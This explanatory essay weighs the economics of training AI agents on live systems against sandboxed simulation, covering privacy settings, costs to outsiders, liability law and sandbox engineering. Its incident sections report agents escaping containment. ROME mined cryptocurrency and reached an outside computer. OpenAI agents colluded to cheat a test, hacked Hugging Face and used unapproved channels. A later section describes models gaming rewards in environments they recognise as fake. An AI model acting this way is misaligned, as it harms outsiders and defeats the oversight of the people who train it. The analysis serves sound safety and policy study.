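If a customer turns off a setting called Privacy Mode, Cursor may store their code, prompts and editor actions and train models on them, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Cursor doesn't train on customers' data while the setting is on. It is on by default for teams, and administrators can stop members from turning it off, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. The live training data therefore probably comes mostly from individuals, whose projects may differ from those of large companies.

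Anthropic has a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Claude Code. Since August 2025, under its *Data policies*, the company has trained new models on data from free and paid personal accounts if the user's setting allows it. That doesn't mean it updates them every few hours, as Cursor does.

The editor Zed asks for much more specific consent, storing a conversation only if the user chooses to rate a response. This protects privacy well but yields few examples, and each comes with the kind of rating that misled OpenAI. Better rewards tend to require more intrusive data collection. To learn whether an edit survived, for example, a developer has to keep monitoring the user's code after the conversation ends.

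A change of owner can complicate earlier promises. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor's engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX's AI division introduced its Grok Bot assistant in August 2026, though an investigation doesn't establish that any data was misused. Cursor now tells customers that Grok Bot's data flows are separate from the editor's.

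Agreeing to let a company use your data is also different from agreeing to take part in an experiment. Privacy Mode determines whether Cursor may learn from a customer's work, but Cursor doesn't promise in its terms that customers who turn it on will receive only established versions of the model.

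## Who pays when an agent in training affects outsiders?

Outsiders usually pay for small harms themselves, because the harms are hard to trace and each one costs too little to justify a lawsuit. Developers are more likely to pay when the harm is large enough to attract a regulator's attention.

These external costs don't appear in the developer's accounts, so practising on other people's systems looks cheaper than it really is.

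### From slow web pages to injuries

| Cost of live training | Who pays now |
|---|---|
| Load on websites | Site owners, for servers and bandwidth, and visitors if pages slow down |
| Spoiled data and accounts | Site owners, and sellers who rely on the site's figures |
| Unwanted purchases | The developer pays the bill, while sellers handle returns and lose other sales |
| Unwanted messages | Recipients, in wasted time |
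| Security breaches | The company attacked and its customers, unless they recover the money later |
| Injury | The injured person first, then the developer or its insurer if there is a settlement |

The load from one training run is usually small. In the *WebGym* speed test, the agents took about 13 actions a second in total. Since 20 websites account for about half the tasks, each of those sites would receive roughly one action every three seconds, too little for a large shop to notice. But if a developer directed all 13 actions a second at a small library's catalogue, readers might find it slow or unavailable.

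Even heavy practice costs a site little in bandwidth. The 64,000 attempts on a single site in the earlier example would involve about 845,000 actions. If each action loaded a 2.5-megabyte page and the owner paid five cents per gigabyte (both guesses), the bill would be about $106.

Spoiled data could cost the owner more. Suppose a shop has 1,000 visitors and 30 orders a day, so 3% of visitors buy something. If agents in training add 600 visits in one day and order nothing, the rate appears to fall to 1.9%. The owner may then scrap a new page design that was working well.

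An agent's messages can waste people's time. If an agent sends 10,000 enquiries to small businesses and each takes 30 seconds to read and dismiss, the recipients lose about 83 hours in total.

### ROME and the Hugging Face break-in

ROME is a coding agent built by researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. During training, it used computing resources to mine cryptocurrency and connected to an outside computer, both without permission. The researchers had intended to contain it, and their paper *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the part of the system that runs the practice environments as "secure, sandboxed". Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* quotes them as saying the behaviour arose "without any explicit instruction".

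ROME used computing from its own training allocation, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, so the developers bore that cost. After an alert from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, the researchers tightened the restrictions and changed the training. No outsider is known to have lost money, and the cost of the wasted computing does not seem to have been published.

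The second incident did harm an outsider. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a security evaluation rather than training. The public broadcaster KQED explains that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour without payment from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had been helping one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack, most often to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it.

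Both developers had meant to contain their agents, so neither incident shows a developer choosing to train without a sandbox. The incidents show that a sandbox doesn't eliminate the expected harm. Similar problems can also arise in training. OpenAI has said that its agents had been communicating through unapproved channels during training since May.

Hugging Face paid for the first response. It detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, and found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The cost doesn't appear to be public. If ten engineers spent two weeks on the response at $150 an hour, their time alone would have cost $120,000.

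OpenAI paid for the outside investigators' computing. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a reader cites METR's estimate of about $400,000 at customer prices. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

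The slowdown probably cost far more than the investigation. The $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research computing in 2026 is about $52 million a day. If the slowdown wasted a tenth of that each day for ten days, it would have cost OpenAI another $52 million. Taxpayers also paid for the investigations that Alabama and California opened.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards, among other things. It also alleges public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew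 were dangerous.

These claims would also apply to an agent still in training. Bonta objects to how OpenAI trains and tests its models, and alleges that it deliberately removes protections during both. The danger to the public doesn't depend on whether the model is on sale. The claim about misleading statements is narrower, because a developer that had promised nothing about safety would be harder to accuse of deception.

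Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). According to the suit, OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, or about 0.002% of the projected research computing budget. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, they would total $5 billion. The effect on OpenAI therefore depends heavily on how the court counts violations and what changes it orders.

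Even a large penalty might do little to compensate Hugging Face. The suit asks for restitution, but that means returning money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained. Hugging Face's losses were mainly staff time and damaged trust, so it would probably need its own lawsuit or a settlement to get compensation.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also pointed to its stronger safeguards and published investigations. Other laboratories' problems may make OpenAI seem less careless by comparison, but they don't reduce the harm to outsiders and, if anything, suggest that the total harm is larger.

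### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop using a customer's Amazon account. In March 2026, a district court barred the assistant from Amazon's store. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order on 4 August.

Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company suing under the provision Amazon used must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without permission, or beyond what was permitted, and obtained information, causing at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

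The court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the customer's machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the browser contacts Amazon. The court therefore held that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing the store.

The ruling still stands. On 10 September the court turned down Amazon's latest attempt to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, in which it relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

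An agent in training would probably get less protection from this ruling than a shopping assistant does. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies to ask who controls the agent and whose servers contact the website. In training, the developer rather than a customer chooses the task, and usually runs the browser on its own machines, which connect directly to the site. The judges also worried that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice", but a training run doesn't serve consumers.

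A website owner suing under the anti-hacking law would still have to show that the developer lacked permission, which is easier for a password-protected account than for a page that anyone can read. The $5,000 threshold also rules out claims over minor harm, such as the $106 bandwidth bill in the earlier example, unless the owner spent a lot investigating the traffic.

The law fits accidental escapes less well because it requires intentional access by a person. A developer clearly intends the visit when it sends an agent to a shop, but if the agent breaks out of a sandbox, the developer can say that it meant to keep the agent contained. The victim may then have to argue that the developer was careless. The Ninth Circuit left such claims open.

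### Terms that forbid automated visitors

Many websites ban automated access in their terms of use. Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September 2026 after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users saw a message saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

Such terms can apply to an agent in training if the developer has agreed to them, for instance by opening an account for practice. It's less clear that a developer accepts them just by having an agent read public pages. The terms also don't help people who aren't parties to the contract, such as a seller whose last item the agent reserves.

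An owner who proves a breach may still not recover much money, because they generally have to show what the breach cost them. In practice, owners rely more on blocking agents and closing accounts. They can only do this if they recognise the agent, and Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity had earlier declined to label its assistant in a way that would have let Amazon detect it.

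### When liability makes a developer careful

Economists judge accident law partly by whether it leads people to take precautions that are worth their cost. Let x be what a developer spends on precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and H the harm it would do. The best choice for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x)·H.

The table gives invented figures for a training run in which an escape would do $10 million of harm.

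| Precautions | Cost | Chance of escape | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network rules | $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Isolated network | $200,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Isolated network with constant monitoring | $500,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $600,000 |

The isolated network has the lowest total cost, but a developer that pays nothing for accidents will choose the basic rules. Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm it causes, even if it was careful. The totals in the table then become its own costs, so it chooses the isolated network.

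Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it was careless. A common test is whether it left out a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. If isolating the network costs $200,000 and prevents $800,000 of expected harm, leaving it out would be negligent. If constant monitoring costs another $300,000 but prevents only another $100,000 of expected harm, the law wouldn't require it.

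Both rules lead to the same precautions here, but under negligence the victims still bear $200,000 of expected harm from each run, so a careful developer has no financial reason to do less live training. Under strict liability it does, because every extra rollout adds to the damages it expects to pay. In the earlier break-even example, strict liability would lower the developer's break-even point to society's.

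Strict liability can also make victims careless. A site owner who expects full compensation has less reason to set up even a simple limit on how fast visitors can send requests. But leaving protection entirely to victims can be wasteful. If each of the 127,645 websites in *WebGym*'s training tasks spent $50 on blocking agents, they would spend about $6.4 million in total, while a developer can slow down its own agent with a few lines of code. Bonta similarly argues in the complaint that the public shouldn't have to pay for protection against AI companies' unsafe experiments.

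### Why victims often don't get paid

All of this assumes that developers pay for the harm they are liable for. In the example, a developer that expects to pay for less than a quarter of that harm will save money by choosing the basic network rules.

Many victims lose too little to justify suing. At $20 an hour, the 30 seconds it takes to dismiss an unwanted message are worth about 17 cents. The 10,000 recipients lose about $1,700 in total, which wouldn't cover a lawyer's fees even if they sued together. An attorney general can act for a whole state, but is unlikely to do so over $1,700. If a hundred developers each cause that much harm, the total is about $170,000, but each case is still too small to pursue.

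Other victims can't tell who harmed them. A site owner may see only a burst of visits from rented servers, and even OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to the California complaint, OpenAI has publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 loss-of-control incidents. If victims could bring claims only over disclosed incidents, and every incident caused equal harm, OpenAI would expect to pay for about a third of the total harm. That is just enough to justify the isolated network in the example. The real share could be lower because some victims of disclosed incidents won't sue. However, many of the incidents may not have harmed outsiders.

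A developer may also be unable to pay. A start-up with $1 million can't lose more than that, however much harm it does. With basic network rules, its expected loss is 10% of $1 million, or $100,000. An isolated network would cost $200,000 and leave an expected loss of about $20,000, so basic rules are cheaper. In this example, liability gives a developer a financial reason to isolate the network only if the developer has at least $2.5 million to lose.

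A large laboratory could easily pay $10 million, but its agents may also be able to do more damage. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. If an agent disabled a hospital network or a power grid, the damage could exceed what even a very rich company could pay, and no payment would fully compensate for deaths.

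Liability works better for self-driving cars than for web agents, because a crash has an obvious victim with a large loss and the car is usually still at the scene. Uber and Cruise both reached settlements after their crashes. A web agent that wastes a few seconds of a million people's time may do as much total harm as a minor car crash, but its developer is much less likely to have to compensate anyone.

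## Does economic pressure push capable agents toward unsandboxed training?

Economic pressure clearly pushes developers to learn from live data. In coding, robotics and driving, it also pushes them to let agents learn from live work. But there is little evidence that it pushes them to remove a sandbox they could keep. Developers who have described their training systems kept their sandboxes as their agents took on harder tasks.

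### The argument in five steps

The argument that capable agents will end up training outside any sandbox goes like this:

1. Simulators leave out what matters most in long, open-ended work, such as how people react and what happens months later.
2. This omission costs more as agents improve, because they have already learned what simulators can teach.
3. Live rollouts get cheaper, because better agents make fewer mistakes and customers pay for their work.
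4. Outsiders bear part of the harm, so live training looks cheaper to the developer than it really is.
5. A developer that waits for better simulators falls behind rivals that don't.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

The best-known case for learning from the world is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning. The paper divides recent AI into periods. In the "era of simulation", agents mastered games by practicing in simulators with clear rewards. They never progressed to real problems, which are open-ended and have many, often vague, measures of success. Language models then gained breadth by learning from human writing, but Silver and Sutton argue that imitation alone probably can't take an agent far beyond what people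 already know.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that agents learn from a "stream" of experience lasting months or years, with rewards based on what actually happens instead of an expert's guess about what will work. For example, a fitness assistant could combine a user's heart rate, sleep and step count into a single reward. If the assistant recommended late-night runs and the user complained of being tired, the system could give sleep more weight. A simulator would struggle to reproduce this experience because nobody can reliably predict how that person's body and habits will respond.

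However, "experience" in this sense doesn't have to be unsandboxed. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal mathematical proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with proof-checking software. That software is real, but it can run on an isolated computer without affecting anyone. They also suggest that agents could plan with learned simulators, and that a materials simulator could supply rewards.

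Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in. But they point out that physical experience takes time. Even an AI-designed drug, for example, needs real trials. They say this delay "may provide a natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

The same delay also puts the developer at a disadvantage. If a health assistant needs three months to find out whether its advice worked, it gets four rounds of feedback a year. Having ten thousand users would make each round more informative but wouldn't add more rounds. A rival with a rough simulator could run thousands of rounds in that year. The delay therefore gives developers a strong reason to build simulators, and it slows progress only where simulators don't work.

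Sutton was blunter in 2026, when he called synthetic data "a big mistake" and said any simulation of the world is "microscopic", according to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data...*.

Silver seems more willing to use built environments. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by two of the company's investors, Huang and Lin, describes an agent that learns "in a world built to teach it". NVIDIA, which is working with the company on its training system, writes of models that learn "through simulation and experience". Both descriptions come from business partners rather than a technical plan, but neither suggests that the company has given up on simulators.

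### The case for staying in simulation

Developers can't reset or speed up most live systems, which makes it hard to compare many attempts at the same task. They also have less control over grading, because they can't hide answers on somebody else's website or stop changes to it from affecting the score. By contrast, the training system in *LEGO-RL* hides a code repository's history while the agent works, so the agent can't look up the answer there, and packages everything the tests need in advance, so a change elsewhere on the internet can't alter the score.

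Building an environment doesn't guarantee a good grader. Epoch AI notes that training a model to imitate good attempts can be more practical when a reliable grader is hard to get. Silver and Sutton argue that the world provides many usable signals, such as sales, exam results and error rates. But their list also includes "likes", which resemble the thumbs-up ratings that contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

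Better agents also make simulators cheaper by building them. But Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025) calls it unlikely that AI will soon build high-quality environments with little human help. Its guess is that this would require AI that can complete 24-hour tasks with 80% reliability, which might arrive three years after publication.

A year later, Huang and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's agents were building training environments. An agent sets up the software and the task inside a sandbox, and the system saves the result as a reusable environment. The builders use separate accounts from the agents in training, and the system deletes leftover files so that the files don't reveal the reference answers. DeepSeek's approach shows that the fixed cost of simulation can fall as agents improve. It doesn't refute Redwood Research's forecast, which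 allowed for substantial AI help along the way, because people still write the builders' instructions.

In the earlier break-even example, a $20,000 replica paid for itself after about 286,000 live rollouts. If better agents halved the cost of a live rollout to $0.05, the break-even point would rise to a million rollouts. If they also cut the cost of the replica to $1,000, the break-even point would fall to 50,000. Cheaper live practice therefore favours live training only if its cost falls faster than the cost of simulation.

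A company can also lose its product after a serious accident. This risk is a strong deterrent in driving, as the Cruise crash showed. It seems weaker for software, since OpenAI kept its products on the market after the Hugging Face break-in.

### How much do simulators leave out?

Sutton's objection is strongest where an agent has to deal with people. The Next Web quotes him as saying, "There's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds". His broader reason is the "big world hypothesis", which Khurram Javed, his former student and now business partner, presented in a 2023 talk at the Alberta research institute Amii. The hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best behaviour even with unlimited data. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* extends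 the idea to simulators and concludes that approximations need continual updating.

The hypothesis is a good reason to keep updating an agent, but a weaker reason to let the agent act on live systems while it learns, because developers can also update it using fresh recordings. The search agents trained on fictional worlds also showed that an incomplete simulator can teach useful behaviour.

The gaps matter more in some fields than in others. The Next Web notes that Sutton's objection matters least in mathematics and code, where software can check the answers. Jackson and colleagues similarly say that coding suits reinforcement learning partly because a developer can copy a programmer's computer much more faithfully than a robot's surroundings.

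Small gaps in a simulator matter more on long tasks. Suppose that something missing from the simulator, such as a colleague changing their mind, gives an agent a 2% chance of failing in each hour of work. The agent would fail 2% of one-hour tasks for this reason, but 55% of forty-hour tasks. Fixing the gap would hardly help a weak agent, which would fail most forty-hour tasks anyway, but it would raise the success rate of an agent with no other weaknesses from 45% to 100% on those tasks.

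The calculation supports the claim that omissions do more harm as agents improve, but it assumes that a single lapse ruins the task and that the agent can't learn to recover in simulation. Direct evidence is scarce. The published comparisons mostly use small models on short tasks, and Cursor's gains from live training were small.

Longer tasks also justify spending more on simulation. Erdil and colleagues estimated $2,400 of computing over a task's lifetime and added that tasks involving several agents could cost more. Redwood Research estimated that the computing for training on a hard software task costs $10 to $1,000, and suggested that developers could reasonably spend a similar amount on building the environment. A budget of $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each.

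A developer that needs its agent to practice with real people doesn't necessarily have to release it half-trained on the public. For $10,000, the developer could instead pay people $50 an hour to play customers and colleagues for 200 hours. They could react unpredictably, but they would have agreed to take part, and the agent could stay in a sandbox. However, they wouldn't behave exactly like real customers, and they would be too expensive for routine practice.

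### Models that notice a fake environment

Federico Cassano, the research lead for Cursor's Composer 2, gives another reason to train on real systems. In the interview published by Sequoia Capital, Cassano says a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake and "has different behaviors during RL than in production". It may then try tricks that earn a higher reward in the fake environment.

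Suppose an agent honestly solves 60% of its tasks, but recognises a fake environment in 20% of training rollouts and always cheats successfully in those. Its training score is 0.8 × 60% + 20% = 68%, but it still solves 60% of customers' tasks. If it learns to recognise fake environments in 40% of rollouts, its score rises to 76% even though its work hasn't improved, so training would reward it for spotting simulators.

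Cassano doesn't say in the interview how often this happens, so it could be a major problem or an occasional nuisance. Live training would remove the cues that mark an environment as fake, but not the incentive to cheat, as Composer's deliberately broken tool calls showed.

Cursor has responded mainly by making its practice environments more realistic. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the filter on their internet traffic redirects it at a lower level instead of using the proxy settings that programs normally use. Each machine receives a certificate that makes its programs trust the filter. An agent could perhaps find the certificate, but the environment looks more like an ordinary computer, and its traffic is still filtered. A developer can therefore respond to Cassano's problem without removing the sandbox.

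### Cheaper mistakes, careless rivals

Live training is cheap only once an agent is good enough to keep its customers. Cassano says this is why Cursor can't use it to create a model from scratch. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing for Composer's practice sessions, calls live training the "cherry on top", though Cassano hopes its role will grow much larger. Live training is also inefficient for now, because Cursor's GPUs sit idle for long periods between updates.

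Better agents don't necessarily cause less harm, since people give them more important work. If an agent makes one $10 mistake in every 100 rollouts, its mistakes cost $0.10 per rollout. If a better agent makes one $10,000 mistake in every 10,000 rollouts, its mistakes cost $1 per rollout. Live practice gets safer only if the chance of a mistake falls faster than the damage per mistake grows.

Uncompensated harm to outsiders distorts the choice between simulation and live training mainly when the two are close in value, as in the middle row of the earlier break-even table.

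Competition pushes developers toward whatever improves an agent fastest, which may well be simulation. Haste is probably the greater danger. Redwood Research describes AI companies as chaotic, with rapid hiring and rushed releases that lead to mistakes in training runs. These conditions could produce a badly configured sandbox even if no one chose to train without one, which is closer to what happened in the ROME and Hugging Face incidents.

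### More data, more action, less containment

The five steps support three different conclusions, each of which needs stronger assumptions than the one before.

Developers will collect more records from real systems because simulators go out of date or leave useful things out. These records can come from people as well as agents, and an agent can learn from them inside a sandbox.

Developers will let agents in training act on real systems only if training on recordings isn't enough, for example because the agent's own choices lead to situations nobody has recorded. That is plausible for a coding assistant with an impatient user or a robot that pushes a cup into an odd position. It is less plausible for web search, where training in simulation has worked about as well as live training.

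Developers will remove containment that they could have kept. Live action on somebody else's system always requires opening one route to the outside world, but not every route. An agent that practises hotel bookings needs to reach only the hotel's website, and the developer can also cap its spending or have a person approve each payment.

To get from live action to less containment, the argument needs an extra premise, which is that the boundary itself costs the developer too much. It might slow the work down, or block tools and websites that the agent needs to learn about. Let g be what the developer gains by removing the boundary, Δp the increase in the chance of an accident, H the harm an accident would do, and φ the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay. Removing the boundary saves the developer money if

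g > φ · Δp · H.

In the earlier liability example, an isolated network cut the chance of a $10 million accident from 10% to 2%, which reduced the expected harm by $800,000. Removing the isolation makes sense for society only if the benefit is greater than that. A developer that expects to pay a third of the harm would remove it for any benefit above about $267,000. Setting up the isolation cost $200,000, so the developer would tolerate about another $67,000 in delays and lost opportunities before it preferred to go without isolation.

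### What does containment cost?

Most available measurements cover the time and computing that sandboxes use. *LEGO-RL* found that the agent's own work takes up most of each rollout, while setting up the sandbox and checking the result add relatively little on average. Start-up time also matters less as tasks get longer. The nine-second start-up of the shopping-site copies described earlier is only 3% of a five-minute rollout and 0.02% of a twelve-hour one.

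Some delays are much longer than the average. Suppose one sandbox in 1,000 stalls for several minutes. A batch of 1,024 rollouts then has a 64% chance of containing at least one stalled sandbox, and a simple training system would wait for it. The system described in *InfiX-V1* (2026) can pause an unfinished rollout, save the state of the agent and its sandbox, update the model and then resume, so slow rollouts don't block training. It also prepares some sandboxes before agents need them. *Sandman* (2026), a paper on another sandbox service, cites measurements by Graviet and colleagues, who also recommend keeping sandboxes ready near the machines that will use them.

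Even a slowdown that wasted 1% of the $52 million a day projected for OpenAI's research computing would cost $520,000 a day. The actual cost would probably be lower, because not all of this computing trains agents and much of the work can continue while a sandbox starts. Dzhulgakov explains that Cursor's main training system, for example, keeps its chips busy by processing finished rollouts while new ones are running.

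Sandboxes can also break the programs inside them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the model's developers first used only gVisor, which isolates a program by handling its requests to the operating system. As they added more sophisticated tasks, a growing number ran into compatibility problems and subtle bugs. The developers kept those tasks sandboxed but moved them to microVMs, small virtual machines that behave more like ordinary Linux computers.

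Other developers have also kept their sandboxes as their models improved. DeepSeek used the same sandbox platform for reinforcement learning from its V3.2 model to V4.1. According to *Sandman*, the Chinese model Kimi K2 trained on Kubernetes, a system that usually runs containers, while its successor K3 used microVMs, which generally isolate programs more strongly. These examples may overstate how often developers keep their sandboxes, since a company that opened its agents' internet access to save time would be less likely to write a paper about it.

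Developers benefit from sandboxes because they stop thousands of parallel rollouts from interfering with each other. *InfiX-V1* gives this as one purpose of its isolation, along with protecting the host machines. But a developer can separate rollouts from each other and still give them all an open internet connection. Commercial pressure therefore gives developers much more reason to isolate rollouts from each other than from the internet.

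Researchers have tried to reduce the overhead of isolation. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) compares a lighter system for computer-using agents with standard Docker containers, keeping the data, rewards and number of rollouts the same. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) trains coding agents on 1,600 tasks with and without containers, and compares preparation time, rollout time and rewards. These comparisons help developers choose between types of sandbox, but they don't measure how much an agent would gain from unrestricted internet access.

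The missing measurement matters most for the claim that containment blocks valuable learning. A developer could test this by training two copies of an agent on the same tasks, one limited to a short list of approved sites and the other with open access, and then comparing them on unfamiliar work. No published experiment of this kind seems to exist for a leading model, so the claim remains a reasonable guess. The evidence on speed suggests that good engineering can keep the delays from containment small.

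### Verdicts by field

The table gives the strength of the economic pressure toward each outcome.

| Field | More live data | More live action | Less containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web reading | Strong, because pages change | Moderate, because live search is cheap but simulation has kept up | Weak, because read-only access is enough |
| Web transactions | Strong, because records of logins and payments are scarce | Unclear, because replicas are easier to reset but live tests are few | Weak so far, but could grow as agents shop for customers |
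| Coding | Strong, because users are hard to simulate | Strong once customers use the agent | Weak for main training, moderate for practice on customers' machines |
| Robot handling | Strong, because simulated contact is unreliable | Strong where robots can earn money | Weak in warehouses, stronger in homes |
| Driving | Strong, because rare events matter | Strong for cars that are already competent | Strong, because nobody can fence off a public road, but permits limit it |

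Coding is a useful test of the argument. Cursor has about as much reason as any developer to learn from live use, yet it runs most of its reinforcement learning in contained machines. If cheap live practice made sandboxes obsolete, Cursor should have been one of the first companies to abandon them.

Developers have trained self-driving cars on driving from public roads for years because that is where the cars must operate, though early trial and error stays in simulation. Whether an agent trains outside a sandbox seems to depend more on how easily a developer can copy or enclose the environment where the agent will work than on how capable the agent is.

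Web transactions are the hardest case to judge. A company whose agent already shops for millions of customers could get training rewards from completed orders, returns and complaints, much as Cursor does from code edits. It would have little need for a separate live training run, but experimental versions of the agent would be spending real money.

### What would change the verdict?

Two observations would count against the view that economic pressure leads to unsandboxed training:

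- A leading model trained only in contained environments does as well as a live-trained one on week-long jobs with real customers and colleagues.
- Companies with plenty of live users get less and less benefit from live training as their simulators improve.

Three would count against the view that developers will stay in sandboxes:

- A controlled experiment finds that open internet access during training makes a strong agent much better for the same computing cost.
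- A leading developer moves most of its reinforcement learning from contained machines to other people's systems.
- A company causes a serious accident during live training but keeps its customers and permits, and its rivals then loosen their own restrictions.

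## What would change the incentives?

Cheaper simulators would give developers less reason to train on live systems, and having to pay for accidents would make them more careful when they do. Simulator prices are already falling quickly, but the law is changing more slowly, and most of it deals with released products rather than agents in training.

In the cost model, a simulator pays for itself once it has replaced F / (c − k·s) live rollouts. Cheaper environments lower F, the cost of building the simulator, and more realistic ones lower k, the number of simulated rollouts needed to replace a live one. Charges for access raise c, the cost of a live rollout. Liability adds the harm to outsiders, e, to the developer's costs, and containment rules reduce that harm directly.

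### Shared libraries of environments

If ten laboratories shared a $20,000 replica site, each would pay $2,000, and the break-even point in the earlier example would fall from 286,000 live rollouts to about 29,000.

Sharing environments is difficult when every training system connects to them differently. The open-source project OpenEnv offers a common interface: reset() starts an attempt, step() carries out an action and state() returns the current situation. According to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026), a committee that includes Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Meta's PyTorch team has coordinated the project since June.

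Prime Intellect, which sells computing and training services, runs a larger library. Its *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) reported more than 400 environments and tests, of which the company had reviewed about 80. The company offered contributors $100 to $500 for simple environments and $1,000 to over $5,000 for complex ones. The library now holds more than 2,500, according to the company's *Own Your Intelligence*. Its *Releasing Lab* (2026) reports that users ran more than 10,000 training jobs while its training service was in beta. Some of these may have been tiny, like the announcement's sample job, which teaches a small model to reverse text.

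The best evidence that such environments work comes from a project with NVIDIA, one of Prime Intellect's investors. The companies built 2,500 office tasks and trained an NVIDIA model on them for about 11 hours with 128 GPUs. The model's score on a public test of office automation rose from 34.0% to 57.7%. At $5 per GPU-hour, the computing would have cost about $7,000. Buying 2,500 tasks at the going rate of at least $200 each would have cost at least $500,000. Sharing the tasks could therefore save far more than cheaper computing would.

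The main objection to a common interface is that it doesn't make a bad environment better. OpenEnv leaves scoring to the people who build each environment. In *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), the project's maintainers describe an environment where a model had to draw a pelican on a bicycle. The automatic checks rewarded bicycle-like shapes even though the model hadn't learned to draw the bird. They also describe a calendar environment where agents succeeded about 90% of the time when tasks named the exact calendar, but only about 40% when tasks described it in ordinary language. Agents that practised only the easier version would miss much of what makes real scheduling difficult.

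### Websites written by agents

Coding agents can reduce F much further. In *InfiniteWeb*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated working websites for about $1.93 each. Their system first writes the tasks, then builds a site and fixes it until the functions needed for those tasks pass automatic tests. Training on 600 tasks from such sites raised a 7-billion-parameter agent's success rate on OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop software, from 24.5% to 31.4%.

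Checking the sites costs more than generating them. In a pilot study for *WebHarbor*, 13 of 26 agent-built sites had visual defects and 14 had broken or shallow functions. People then reviewed each site two or three times, for one to two hours each time. At $50 an hour, that would cost $100 to $300 per site, at least 50 times as much as generating one. In the earlier example, even a $300 site would pay for itself after about 4,300 live rollouts. But *WebHarbor* relied on volunteers, and the $300 excludes the time they spent guiding the coding agents.

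Some workplaces are hard to reproduce in simulation, however much a developer spends. The Qwen team argues in *Qwen-AgentWorld* that code-written environments suit only domains that can be "programmatically specified". That includes a shop's stock system but not a customer's changing mood.

### Test copies from the software's owner

A software company can provide a better copy of its product than an outsider can because it has the original code and knows the unusual cases. Barber and Denain call such companies natural partners for AI laboratories and mention a partnership between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists. A copy from the owner lowers both F and k. It also avoids the risk that an outsider's copy infringes the site's trademarks or copyright.

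Many companies already provide something similar for programmers. Stripe, for example, has test cards that go through the payment process without moving money. An agent could use them to practise checkout on the real software, with no sale to reverse.

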